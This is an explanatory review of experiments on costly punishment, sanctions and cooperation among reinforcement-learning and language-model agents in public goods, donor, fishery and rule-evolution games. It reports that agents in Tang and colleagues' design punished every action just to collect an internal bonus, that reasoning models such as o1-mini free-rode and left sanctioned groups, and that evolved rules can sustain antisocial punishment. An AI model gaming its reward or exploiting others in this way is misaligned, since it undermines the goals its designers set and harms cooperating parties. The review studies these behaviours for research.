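Agents never learned to avoid the poison without a taboo. When there was one, they first stopped hitting unmarked agents, then became better at hitting marked ones, and only then began to avoid the forbidden berries. Compliance had to come after enforcement because agents could safely break the taboo until others could punish them for it.

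The silly rule initially led agents to eat more forbidden berries and punish each other more. Later, they spent less time poisoned and ate fewer forbidden berries than agents with one taboo, even though twice as many kinds were forbidden. Their punishment also stayed accurate, while some populations with only the useful taboo went back to punishing unmarked agents. Köster and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice, since a second taboo gives agents more offences to learn from.

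The silly rule had a weaker effect on the group's total reward, raising it only in the middle stages of learning. Each justified punishment lowers the total by 20 points, and each mistaken one lowers it by 55. In the abstract of the 2022 journal version, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster and colleagues make the stronger claim that the silly rule improved overall returns.

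This game also lacks the central conflict of a public goods game. An agent that avoids the poison helps itself, and berries regrow so quickly that agents hardly compete for them. The experiment shows that agents can learn to enforce a given rule, even a useless one, when they are rewarded for enforcing it. It does not show that they would enforce contributions to a public good when doing so lowers their own reward.

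### A built-in wish to punish with the group

In Köster and colleagues' game, the environment decided what was forbidden. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), agents instead learn what is forbidden from a public record of who punished whom, and in what situation. Each agent trains a classifier network to predict whether the group would disapprove of what another agent is doing. The agent then receives an internal bonus for punishing when the classifier predicts disapproval, and an internal penalty twice as large for punishing when it doesn't.

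In one of their two games, agents plant and eat red, green or blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of it there is, so everyone benefits if the group concentrates on one. Half the agents prefer red and half prefer green. Planting takes time that an agent could spend eating, so each would rather leave the planting to others. In the other game, agents have to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up.

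Agents with the classifier earned more than ordinary learners in both games and were better at settling on one colour or one kind of pollution. They punished about as often as ordinary learners in the berry game and more often in the cleaning game, but the classifier changed whom they punished. Ordinary learners had a selfish reason to punish, because a hit freezes a competitor for berries or apples.

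The resulting norms were partly accidental. If agents happened to plant blue berries early in training and punish those who planted nothing, the classifiers learned this pattern and the bonus reinforced it. Some populations therefore settled on planting blue berries, even though no agent preferred them.

These norms also depended on freezing the classifiers, which Vinitsky and colleagues did after 50 million steps. When they let the classifiers keep learning, the group's reward rose early and then fell. It may have fallen because agents stopped free riding so completely that the classifiers received no new examples of it and no longer classified it as an offence. This resembles the drift in Axelrod's metanorms game, where vengefulness declined while nobody defected.

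Agents can also learn to punish just to collect the internal bonus. When Tang and colleagues tried this design in the Coin Game, both agents ended up punishing every action, and neither learned to pick up coins.

### From a small loss to a small profit

Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, tested how much the results depend on rewarding the punisher. Five agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player gets a higher reward by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The agents learned by deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the long-run reward of each action. They trained for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds, and Dasgupta and Musolesi repeated each experiment 20 times.

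After each round, depending on the version, agents could punish the partner they had just played (direct punishment), an agent from another pair (third-party punishment), or both. Each of the three versions ran with random partners and with partner selection, in which agents chose partners by reputation. Cooperating and punishing defectors improved an agent's reputation, while defecting and punishing cooperators damaged it.

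Punishing lowered the punisher's reward by 10 and the target's by only 3, whereas punishment usually takes more from the target than from the punisher. Punishers of defectors received 7 units in one scheme, for a net loss of 3, and 12 in the other, for a net gain of 2. Punishers of cooperators received nothing.

With the 7-unit payment, agents in every version stopped punishing and eventually defected. Punishers could gain a better reputation and so attract more partners, but this did not make up for a loss of 3 units. With the 12-unit payment, agents in every version learned to cooperate at high levels, as the next table shows.

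| Who could punish | Cooperation | Total reward | Punishment of cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner | High, but the lowest of the three | Highest | Widespread at first, then almost none |
| A third party | Higher | In between | Less at first, but never disappears |
| Both | Highest, and reached soonest | Lowest | Never disappears |

The ranking by total reward reverses the ranking by cooperation because agents mistakenly punished cooperators. Punishing a defector lowers the population's total reward by 1 unit after the payment, while punishing a cooperator lowers it by 13. When both partners and third parties could punish, agents had twice as many chances to make this mistake.

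Direct punishers learned to avoid the mistake because most agents in their populations defected until about episode 350, which gave them many chances to learn which punishments increased their reward. Third-party punishment produced cooperation sooner, possibly before every agent had met enough defectors to learn this. The silly rule in Köster and colleagues' game may also help by giving agents more offences to practise punishing.

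Partner selection made a smaller difference. It raised both cooperation and total reward under direct punishment, but slightly slowed the rise of cooperation in the other two versions. Agents in all versions learned to choose cooperators as partners. Giving agents access to reputations when they decided whom to punish caused defection to spread.

### Who pays for enforcement

Enforcement is self-funded if punishers fund it from their own earnings, and subsidised if someone else reimburses or rewards them. The next table shows what a punisher gains or loses each time it punishes an offender.

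| Experiment | Punisher's net reward | Who pays the punisher | Do agents learn to punish offenders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Köster and colleagues | 35 − 20 = +15 | The offender, who loses 35 | Yes |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | An internal bonus | The designer | Yes |
| Dasgupta and Musolesi, lower payment | 7 − 10 = −3 | Mostly an outside source | No |
| Dasgupta and Musolesi, higher payment | 12 − 10 = +2 | Mostly an outside source | Yes |
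| Tang and colleagues | A loss equal to the fine | Nobody | No, a formula makes them punish |

Dasgupta and Musolesi compare the 12-unit reward to a legal system that lets enforcers take an offender's property. But the offender loses only 3 units, so at least 9 of the 12 must come from elsewhere. In Köster and colleagues' version, the punisher receives exactly what the offender loses, but the environment still has to mark every offender correctly and transfer the points.

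Tang and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that punishing is directly rewarded. This objection is weaker for software agents, because an operator can easily add such a reward. The reward would count towards the agents' payoffs, so payoff-driven selection would favour punishers for the same reason that learning does. But the enforcement would depend on the operator and would not be self-sustaining in the sense of the first section. Köster and colleagues kept their rewards in place throughout, as did Dasgupta and Musolesi, so neither study shows how long agents would keep punishing without them. Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents would probably stop, since a loss of 3 units was enough to prevent them from learning to punish.

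Agents that receive a bounty for each offence they punish also earn less as offences become rarer. In the populations with direct punishment and random partners, cooperation kept fluctuating slightly after episode 750, and free riding increased when punishment declined. The model of paid enforcers by Wang, Song and colleagues produces similar cycles when enforcement is profitable only against defectors.

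### Selecting what agents find rewarding

The designers of these experiments chose what their agents would find rewarding, but selection can also determine this. In their 2018 work on evolved rewards, Wang and colleagues trained 50 agents that played in groups of five. In the Cleanup game, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, which brings them no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back only where other apples remain nearby, so agents that pick too fast ruin the orchard.

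Ordinary learners failed to cooperate even though punishers gave up far less than in the experiments above, with a fee of 1 for imposing a fine of 50. The learners earned a total of about 0 in Cleanup and about 400 in Harvest, where 400 is roughly what a group gets if everyone picks as fast as possible.

Wang and colleagues then added the evolving reward networks described in the first section, which based each agent's internal reward on the recent rewards of all five players. Selection depended only on apples collected minus fees and fines.

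| Reward network | Group-mates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Random, or similarly cooperative | Poor in both games |
| Each agent has its own | Random | Poor in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| Each agent has its own | Similarly cooperative | High in both games |
| All five players share one | Random | High in both games |

When each agent had its own reward network and groups were random, agents with generous networks earned less than the selfish agents they helped, so selection favoured selfish networks. Sharing a network within the group removed this disadvantage, because networks were selected on the group's return and a selfish network never played alongside a generous one it could exploit. If operators could choose each agent's reward network separately, generous networks would lose this protection.

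Selection did not achieve this by strengthening enforcement. In Harvest, agents with the best shared networks punished each other less than agents with individual networks did. The network that evolved in Cleanup seems simply to have made other agents' rewards rewarding, so the agents' goals changed and they needed less punishment.

### Rigid punishers and flexible thieves

Selection can also make agents punish when learning would teach them to stop. *Flexible theft and resolute punishment* (MacGlashan, Littman and Cushman, 2014) simulated Q-learning agents that could steal from each other and punish thieves. Agents reproduced according to their actual payoffs, but each learned from an inherited internal reward that could differ from those payoffs. They typically evolved an inclination to punish thieves that was too strong for experience to remove. They also evolved a weaker inclination not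 to steal, so they could quickly learn to rob victims who didn't punish.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a thief takes 2 units from a victim, and the victim can then give up 1 unit to make the thief lose 3. The thief gains on average if the victim punishes less than two thirds of the time. A victim that learns from its immediate payoff loses 1 unit each time it punishes, so it can learn to stop punishing if the thief persists. An internal reward of more than 1 unit for punishing prevents this, and the thief has to adapt instead.

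If the thief gives up after 20 thefts, the rigid victim loses 60 units, while a victim that never punishes loses 200 over 100 thefts. Selection on actual payoff then favours the rigid victim, even though each act of punishment lowers its payoff. But if the thief never learns, the rigid victim loses 300 units over 100 thefts, 100 more than the victim that never punishes.

Morris, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution of Flexibility and Rigidity in Retaliatory Punishment*, studied this trade-off with evolutionary analysis, simulations and an experiment with people. Flexibility lets a player adjust to different opponents, but it can also lead the player into consistently poor behavior. They found that which effect is stronger depends on how the players learn in the game. In the experiment, people behaved much like the simulated agents, stealing flexibly but punishing resolutely.

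Flexible learners are also at risk in games that don't involve theft. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022) found in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* that in most classic two-player repeated games, learning to maximise one's own payoff is unstable when selection acts on long-run payoffs. *Learning, exploitation and bias in games* describes simulations of other games in which learners need some inherited bias to avoid exploitation.

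Tang and colleagues' agents punish less often when punishment has no effect, a kind of flexibility that thieves could exploit. The agents lose less reward this way against opponents that always defect, but an opponent that learns might keep defecting until the punishment eases. In their tests, opponents trained with a standard algorithm moved towards cooperation instead.

In the theft game, a victim that punishes rigidly can recover what it loses by punishing, because it benefits when the thief stops. In a public goods game, the whole group shares that benefit, so each agent has an incentive to leave the punishing to others, which is the second-order free-rider problem.

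## Do language model agents pay to punish before any selection?

Many language model agents pay to punish, but their fines seldom raise cooperation, and they tend to prefer rewards when both are available. Language models bring habits from training on human text, whereas the reinforcement learning agents in the last section had to discover punishment by trial and error. Selection can only copy or remove behaviors that agents already have, so these habits determine where a population starts. In the earlier example of punishers and defectors, punishers spread only if they made up more than 57% of the population. A population of models that punish by default could start above such a threshold, if they punish free riders.

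### Choosing between groups with and without sanctions

*Corrupted by Reasoning* adapts Gürerk and colleagues' experiment for language models and keeps its payoffs. In each run, seven copies of one model play 15 rounds. In every round, each agent joins either the group with sanctions or the one without, then contributes up to 20 tokens. Members of the group with sanctions can then reward or punish each other. The prompts describe the rules but set no goal.

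The experiments, run in early 2025, compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In the table, free riders are agents that contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Free riders | Punishments per reward | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
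| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning (one run) | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

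The last five rows show reasoning models. They contributed less than the others, but not all of them avoided sanctions. O3-mini with medium reasoning always joined the group with sanctions, and one of its agents contributed exactly 10 tokens in every round. Further runs of o1-preview and o3-mini with high reasoning were too expensive, so their figures come from single runs and are much less certain than the five-run averages for the other models.

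Joining the group with sanctions brought no automatic bonus, as in the original experiment with people. The paper's description of the rules gives an extra 20 tokens per round only to members of that group, which would be a strong reason to join, but the payoffs show that outsiders received the tokens too. Agents running o1-mini averaged 39.8 tokens a round, and they could have averaged at most about 29 if only members had received the extra tokens.

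Sanctions can drive agents away. One o1-mini agent joined the group with sanctions in the first round, contributed 10 tokens and made a loss after other members punished it. It then moved to the group without sanctions, contributed nothing and cited its better payoffs there as a reason to stay.

### Rewards instead of fines

In the experiment with people, players punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave. Every model rewarded more often than it punished, and GPT-4o hardly punished at all.

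Rewards in this game only move tokens from one agent to another, while each token spent on punishment reduces the group's total by four. Llama's agents contributed 18.7 tokens on average, so without punishment they would have earned an average of 40 + 0.6 × 18.7 = 51.2. They earned 46.8, so even their infrequent punishments probably lowered earnings by about 4 tokens per agent per round. GPT-4o's agents contributed 5 fewer tokens than Llama's but earned more. O3-mini with high reasoning earned an average of 37 tokens, less than the 40 each agent would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished.

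Rewards or fines probably did not keep Llama's contributions high. Its agents gave about 18.8 tokens when a punishment took only one token from its target instead of three, and about the same when the multiplier changed from 1.6 to 1.2 or 2.5. These were single runs, but they suggest that Llama contributes by default.

Selection can also work against rewarding. An agent that spends 10 tokens on rewards earns 10 fewer than a group-mate that receives the same amount in rewards but gives none. Under the imitation rule with a strength of 0.1, the agent would copy that group-mate with a probability of 0.73. Unlike the loss from punishing, this loss does not shrink as free riders disappear, because agents also reward full contributors.

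### When fines are the only sanction

Teo used the four-player game from Herrmann and colleagues and offered only punishment. The agents were Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The last column of the table shows how much more punishment an agent received for each extra token it contributed, so a positive number means high contributors received more punishment.

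| Parameters (billions) | Final contribution without punishment | With punishment | Extra punishment per token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

When models had the option to punish, their contributions fell slightly at every model size. In the human studies that Teo uses for comparison, the same option raised final contributions by about 12 tokens. Three of the six models mainly punished high contributors, and only the largest clearly targeted low contributors.

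These targeting results are unstable. They changed with the wording of the prompt, and the 7-billion-parameter model punished low contributors more in the first round but high contributors more over the whole game. Teo's software also counted any reply it could not read as a decision not to punish, so the agents probably punished more than it recorded. All the models come from one family, so other families may behave differently.

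Agents that received more punishment in one round did not punish more in the next, which Teo interprets as a lack of retaliation. A simpler explanation is that agents may not have known they had been fined. The published prompt for punishing lists only the current round's contributions, and the prompts for contributing never mention fines. If agents saw nothing else, they could learn of a fine only by noticing lower earnings, so they would have had little basis for retaliating or for contributing more to avoid a fine.

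A wider test also found that punishment did not help. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran almost the same game with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. For the median model, agents paid to punish in 97% of runs. Final contributions fell in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, by as much as 53% of the endowment. They fell furthest in the models that punished most. Two Qwen3 models never punished, and their contributions did not change.

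Median spending on punishment was 2.5 tokens per agent per round, which lowers the group's earnings by 10 tokens per agent. Full cooperation raises earnings by only 12 tokens per agent over no cooperation, so this much punishment would cancel most of the possible gain.

Models may also give too little weight to what punishing costs them. In *Outraged AI* (2025), GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 punished unfair divisions of money more often than people did. The models' punishment rate jumped when the split went from 15:15 to 16:14, then stayed high as splits became more unequal. People punished less when punishing cost more, but the models were less sensitive to the price. So the models that preferred rewards in the earlier game may still be willing to punish when fines are the only option.

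### Agents that ignore the stakes

Fines can deter free riding only if agents change their behavior when payoffs change. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham et al., 2026) tested whether they do in a game without punishment. Six copies of a model start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 per round for ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120 units, there is a probability p that they all lose their remaining units.

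If everyone contributes a fair share of 20 units, each agent keeps 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40 with probability 1 − p, or 40(1 − p) on average. The group therefore earns more by contributing only when p is above one half.

Four of the five models contributed roughly 20 units at every risk above zero. Four also contributed at zero risk, where every unit is wasted. Huynh and colleagues then replaced the prompt's moral language with neutral wording and told agents that only their own final payoff mattered. The next table gives the average total contribution per agent.

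| Model | Original prompt, no risk | Goal stated, no risk | Goal stated, 10% risk | Goal stated, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Neutral wording alone changed little, so most of the change at zero risk came from stating the goal. Even with the goal stated, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and the fair share at high risk. When asked which strategy earned more at each risk, GPT-5.6 Luna and the Claude and Gemini models were usually right, but under the original prompt they contributed almost the same amount at low and high risk. Extreme caution could explain why a model contributes the fair share at 10% risk, but not why it contributes at zero risk.

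The agents responded to their partners. For every model except Grok 4.20, the behavior of fixed partners explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions, while risk explained almost none. Several stopped contributing once the pool was full, and some gave less when their partners were generous.

Agents may therefore respond more readily to other agents' disapproval than to a change in the payoff rules. *SCENE* (2026) studied verbal sanctions in simulated group chats, where a model might break a local norm such as how formally to address people. Models corrected themselves after 80% of direct complaints but 61% of mocking imitations. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro broke the norm less often if they had seen more examples of it beforehand, but four open-weight models did not. Nobody in these chats had to give up any payoff to complain.

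### Norms in a shared fishery

Agents in the experiments above could not discuss or set rules. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had groups of ten agents fish from a lake whose stock regrew. Each agent began with a short altruistic or selfish instruction. Every round, it decided how hard to fish and whether to punish someone, saw other agents' effort and payoffs, and voted on a policy for the group. The prompts did not explain how fishing effort affected the stock. A run ended when the stock collapsed, an agent starved or 50 rounds had passed.

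DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did best where fish regrew quickly, and it often reached the 50-round limit. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o typically lasted about 30 rounds. One DeepSeek-R1 group went from unlimited fishing to a moderate effort level, and by round 50 it proposed a strict effort range with penalties for violations. A GPT-4o group repeated much the same request for restraint from round 30 onwards.

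Gupta and colleagues also removed the vote, the information about successful peers, or both. Groups that could vote but not learn from peers lasted 27 rounds on average. Groups that could learn from peers but not vote lasted 18, and those that could do neither lasted 16. Agents that learn from successful peers may copy whoever is overfishing at the time, a problem also found in people who copied the highest earners in public goods games.

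The experiment provides little evidence about punishment itself. Gupta and colleagues switched punishment off only in simulations of agents that followed fixed rules, where cooperation then collapsed faster, and not with language models. They describe punishing as lowering the punisher's payoff, but their list of settings puts that reduction at zero. If it was also zero for the language models, the models' use of punishment does not show that they were willing to give up payoff.

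### Do reasoning models still cooperate less?

Reasoning models no longer generally cooperate less than other models, although reasoning can still reduce cooperation in some. The strongest evidence for a gap comes from *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025), which compared models with and without reasoning from four developers. In a one-round public goods game, GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials and o1 in 20%. The rate fell from 100% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 2% with its reasoning version, and from 23% with DeepSeek's V3 to 0% with R1, but only from 99% to 93% when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used extended thinking.

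Reasoning had a less consistent effect on punishment. When a model could pay to punish someone who had treated a third party unfairly, GPT-4o did so in 98% of trials and the reasoning model o1 in 59%, but reasoning made the DeepSeek and Claude models punish more.

In a newer study, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), a model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than its reasoning ability did. The 25 models tested cooperated at rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without its thinking mode and 26.5% with it. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), the reasoning models Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 responded to their partners' behavior rather than simply defecting, cooperating 91%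 of the time with generous partners and 18% with exploitative ones.

Individual models can still react strongly to a request to reason. Bin Tareaf found that telling Qwen3-8B to think step by step cut its cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by 99 percentage points. Listing the two actions in the opposite order cut Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 points. In a population whose prompts change as they are copied, the effect of a harmless rewording could therefore be mistaken for an evolved change in strategy.

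These newer tests mostly measure cooperation, not paid punishment. No published study appears to have repeated the choice between groups with and without sanctions using later reasoning models, so it is unknown whether these models would join the group with sanctions or pay to enforce its norms.

Selection can favor different models depending on whether it copies individuals or groups. When Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 in the same groups for ten rounds, o1 earned more by free riding on GPT-4o's contributions. But all-o1 groups averaged 740 points, compared with 3,932 for all-GPT-4o groups. Copying the highest earner within a mixed group would therefore spread o1, while copying the highest-earning group would spread GPT-4o.

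## What happens when language model agents are selected by payoff?

No published experiment appears to show language model agents continuing to give up payoff to punish others while selection favours agents with higher payoffs. In the closest test, the most cooperative agents almost never punished. In other experiments, punishment rules spread because the experimenters gave them to at least half the agents at the start, or because a search program imposed them on everyone.

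### Survival of the richest donors

In Vallinder and Hughes' donor game, selection acts on individual agents. Each agent is told to maximise its own resources and that only the best-performing half will survive. Agents start with 10 units. Before giving, a donor sees what share of its resources the recipient gave away the last time it was a donor, what share the agent who received that gift had given before that, and so on for up to three steps. No two agents meet twice, so agents can benefit from being generous only through their reputation.

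The results differed by model. Among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, average resources grew over ten generations in three of five runs. In those runs, first-generation agents gave away 50% to 54% of their resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that this growth requires a minimum level of initial cooperation. Average resources fell in all five GPT-4o runs, and several Gemini 1.5 Flash runs improved before cooperation crashed.

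Donors in this game can sanction a stingy recipient by giving less. This leaves the donor richer, so it avoids the loss that usually makes punishers rarer. But later donors may mistake a justified refusal for selfishness, and a longer record helps them tell the difference. When Vallinder and Hughes cut the record to one step, cooperation increased less among Claude agents and no longer emerged among Gemini agents.

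In another version, donors could also pay x units to take 2x from the recipient.

| Model | Encounters with punishment | Average final resources compared with the basic game |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06% | Higher |
| GPT-4o | 1.65% | Little change |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.29% | Much lower |

The five Claude runs contained about 7,200 encounters, so 0.06% is roughly four punishments in total. The threat of punishment may have been enough to cause the improvement, since the prompt warned agents that others might punish them. The improvement could also be due to chance. Three of five Claude runs succeeded without punishment, and even five out of five with it would not be a statistically significant improvement.

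Agents in this experiment could choose whether to punish, and punishing lowered the score that decided their survival. The design can therefore test whether punishers survive, but with only four punishments, selection had almost no punishing behavior to act on. Gemini agents punished far more often, but the published rate covers whole runs, so it does not show whether the punishers among them survived less often than other agents.

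The way new agents form their strategies may explain part of the trends. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes did not run a control without selection, but Pilgrim and colleagues later included one in their market experiment.

Ancestry also matters in such small populations. All 20 final agents descended from one founder in eight of Pilgrim and colleagues' ten runs that charged agents for text, and in none of the runs without selection. If that founder's prompt had also told it to punish, punishment could have spread along with its short answers.

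The donor game results are for models from 2024, so they are weak evidence about current ones.

### Copying assigned strategies

Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, put eight Llama 3 agents into a version of Boyd and Richerson's model of punishment. The agents eat in two groups of four and split the bill. Choosing a cheap meal counts as cooperating, and choosing an expensive one counts as defecting. Each agent's prompt assigns it one of four strategies:

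- Reluctant cooperators defect until someone punishes them, then always cooperate.
- Easy-going cooperators always cooperate and never punish.
- Punishers cooperate and punish defectors.
- Moralists do the same, but also punish agents that fail to punish.

After each meal, an agent compares its payoff, including fees and fines, with another agent's. It may then copy the other's strategy under the imitation rule from the first section, with a strength of 1. The table shows the outcome of one ten-round run for each combination.

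| Starting population | Model sets the fee and fine | Fee 1, fine 3 | Fee 1, fine 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 moralists, 2 punishers, 1 easy-going, 2 reluctant | Reluctant cooperators take over | Moralists and punishers coexist | Moralists take over |
| 2 moralists, 2 punishers, 1 easy-going, 3 reluctant | Reluctant cooperators take over | Moralists take over | Moralists and punishers coexist |

Warnakulasuriya and colleagues suggest that the model set penalties too low to deter defection. Once the experimenters set fixed penalties instead, strategies that punish prevailed in all four runs. Doubling the fine helped moralists in one starting population but not in the other, a difference that may be due to chance.

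Punishing lowered an agent's payoff in these runs, and the agent could stop only by copying another strategy. However, at least half the agents punished from the start, so the runs do not test whether punishers can spread when rare. They also provide little evidence about whether punishers persist, because only one agent in eight began as an easy-going cooperator, the strategy most likely to replace punishers by drift. Without mutation, that strategy could not return once it disappeared.

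The agents carried out their assigned strategies almost without error. The results therefore show that a language model can act out the mathematical model, but not which strategies it would choose for itself.

### Evolving one set of rules for everyone

Selection can also act on a constitution, a list of plain-language rules that every agent receives in its prompt. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* describes a search for good constitutions in which three populations of ten evolve in parallel for 30 iterations. A language model rewrites existing constitutions, mostly the best ones so far, and two simulation runs determine each new version's score. Every five iterations, the top fifth of each population moves to a neighbouring one, which helps the search escape mediocre solutions.

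In the simulated society, six agents gather resources for building projects on a grid. Every ten turns, an overseer removes the agent that has contributed least. The society's score is

S = 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C

where P measures productivity, V is the share of agents that survive and C measures conflict. The best evolved constitution scored 0.556, close to the maximum of 0.6. A constitution based on being helpful, harmless and honest scored 0.249, and one that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote in a single attempt scored 0.332.

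None of the seven evolved rules punishes low contributors. The overseer already removed them, and attacking another agent would have lowered the society's score.

### Evolved rules against rules that agents write

Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, used the same method in a public goods game where an agent could punish another by spending one token to take three from it. Six agents each received 10 tokens a round for 40 rounds, and contributions were multiplied by 1.5. Every ten rounds, the overseer removed the poorest agent.

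The evolved constitution requires agents to contribute all 10 tokens, announce that they will contribute, and punish anyone who contributed less, spending at most one token a round on punishment. Niranjani and colleagues compared it with no constitution and with a system in which agents proposed and voted on rules every ten rounds. They also tested the evolved constitution at multipliers for which it had not evolved. Each score in the table is an average over ten runs.

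| Multiplier | No constitution | Agents write the rules | Evolved constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

At a multiplier of 0.75, every 10 tokens contributed return only 7.5 to the group. Agents with the evolved constitution kept contributing everything, so that constitution, previously the best set of rules, performed worst. Agents that wrote their own rules could see the multiplier and adjust. Niranjani and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by letting agents amend an evolved constitution. That could solve this problem, but it would also let agents vote to abolish the punishment rule.

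The evolved constitution for the grid society also scored higher than the agents' own rules (0.458 versus 0.319). In a game where agents traded with each other, neither method clearly helped.

Across 30 runs in the three settings, agents that wrote their own rules never proposed paying to punish one another. Niranjani and colleagues argue that a self-governing group is reluctant to sanction its own members, while an outside search program has no such reluctance. The 30 runs are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because only ten were public goods games and the trading game had no punishing action.

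In 29 of the 30 runs, the agents also adopted rules with penalties for the system to apply, such as an automatic deduction for contributing too little. These penalties are closer to a central authority or a punishment fund than to peer punishment. But the simulation never collected them, so the experiment compared a punishment that agents could carry out with penalties that were never enforced.

The search program also had help from its instructions, which stated that full contribution was best for the group, and from an evaluation prompt that asked whether the rules "help resist free-riding". Niranjani and colleagues write that evolution "reliably discovers" costly punishment, but they publish only one evolved constitution for the public goods game.

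### Did the punishment rule matter?

The score penalizes punishment twice. Punishment lowers P because each token spent on it destroys four tokens of wealth. It also raises C, which the appendix defines as the share of tokens spent on punishment, although the main text describes C as free riding within teams. The punishment rule could therefore raise the score only by increasing contributions.

Niranjani and colleagues never tested the instruction to contribute 10 tokens without the punishment rule, so it is unknown whether the rule kept contributions high. Agents seem to have used it very little. Societies with the evolved constitution averaged 0.470, close to the 0.475 a society scores when everyone contributes everything and nobody punishes. That score is only 0.475 because agents stop earning once the overseer removes them. The threat of punishment may have kept contributions high, or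 the agents may have just followed the instruction to contribute.

Societies without the evolved constitution probably punished more than societies with it. The published tables list no punishment in any public goods run, but this is inconsistent with the other figures. At a multiplier of 1, contributing moves wealth between agents without changing the total, so every society without punishment should score 0.475. Societies with no constitution scored 0.422 and ended with about 13% less wealth than they should have had. Punishment is the only action in the game that could have destroyed the missing wealth.

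Part of the evolved constitution's advantage may therefore come from reducing punishment, but at the original multiplier of 1.5, higher contributions explain most of the gain.

### Rules for rival factions

Kumar and colleagues evolved separate rules for three cooperators and three free riders that shared a pool. The cooperators' initial rules included an instruction to punish free riders. Over 30 generations, the cooperators' score rose from 0.37 to 0.78 and the free riders' from 0.18 to 0.78.

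Kumar and colleagues attribute this partly to punishment, which gave free riders a reason to contribute. But a faction's score also rose when it made use of the pool and fell when its own members free rode, so the search may have favoured contributing even without punishment. They did not run a version without punishment. The score also had no term for what a faction spent on punishing, so selection put no direct pressure on punishers.

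In another run, the free riders began with rules to contribute nothing and punish only cooperators. The search scored them by how badly the cooperators did, and the cooperators' score stayed at about 0.2. So the same kind of search can sustain antisocial punishment if the score rewards it. Both results come from single runs, although the two factions also ended up about equal at three other multipliers.

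### Enforcement that no agent pays for

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied selection to whole models in *CoopEval*. Six models from 2024 and 2025 played four games in which defecting benefited the individual but hurt the group. The researchers then calculated how the models' shares of a population would change if those with above-average payoffs became more common. Each model started with a sixth of the population, and its behavior stayed fixed for all 1,000 steps of the calculation.

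They repeated this for several arrangements meant to support cooperation. In the table, 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | How it works | Average payoff before selection | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Players meet once | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | The same players meet again and remember earlier moves | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | Players can let a mediator with a public plan choose for them | 0.70 | 1.00 |
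| Contracts | Players can agree on payments that depend on their actions | 0.80 | 1.00 |

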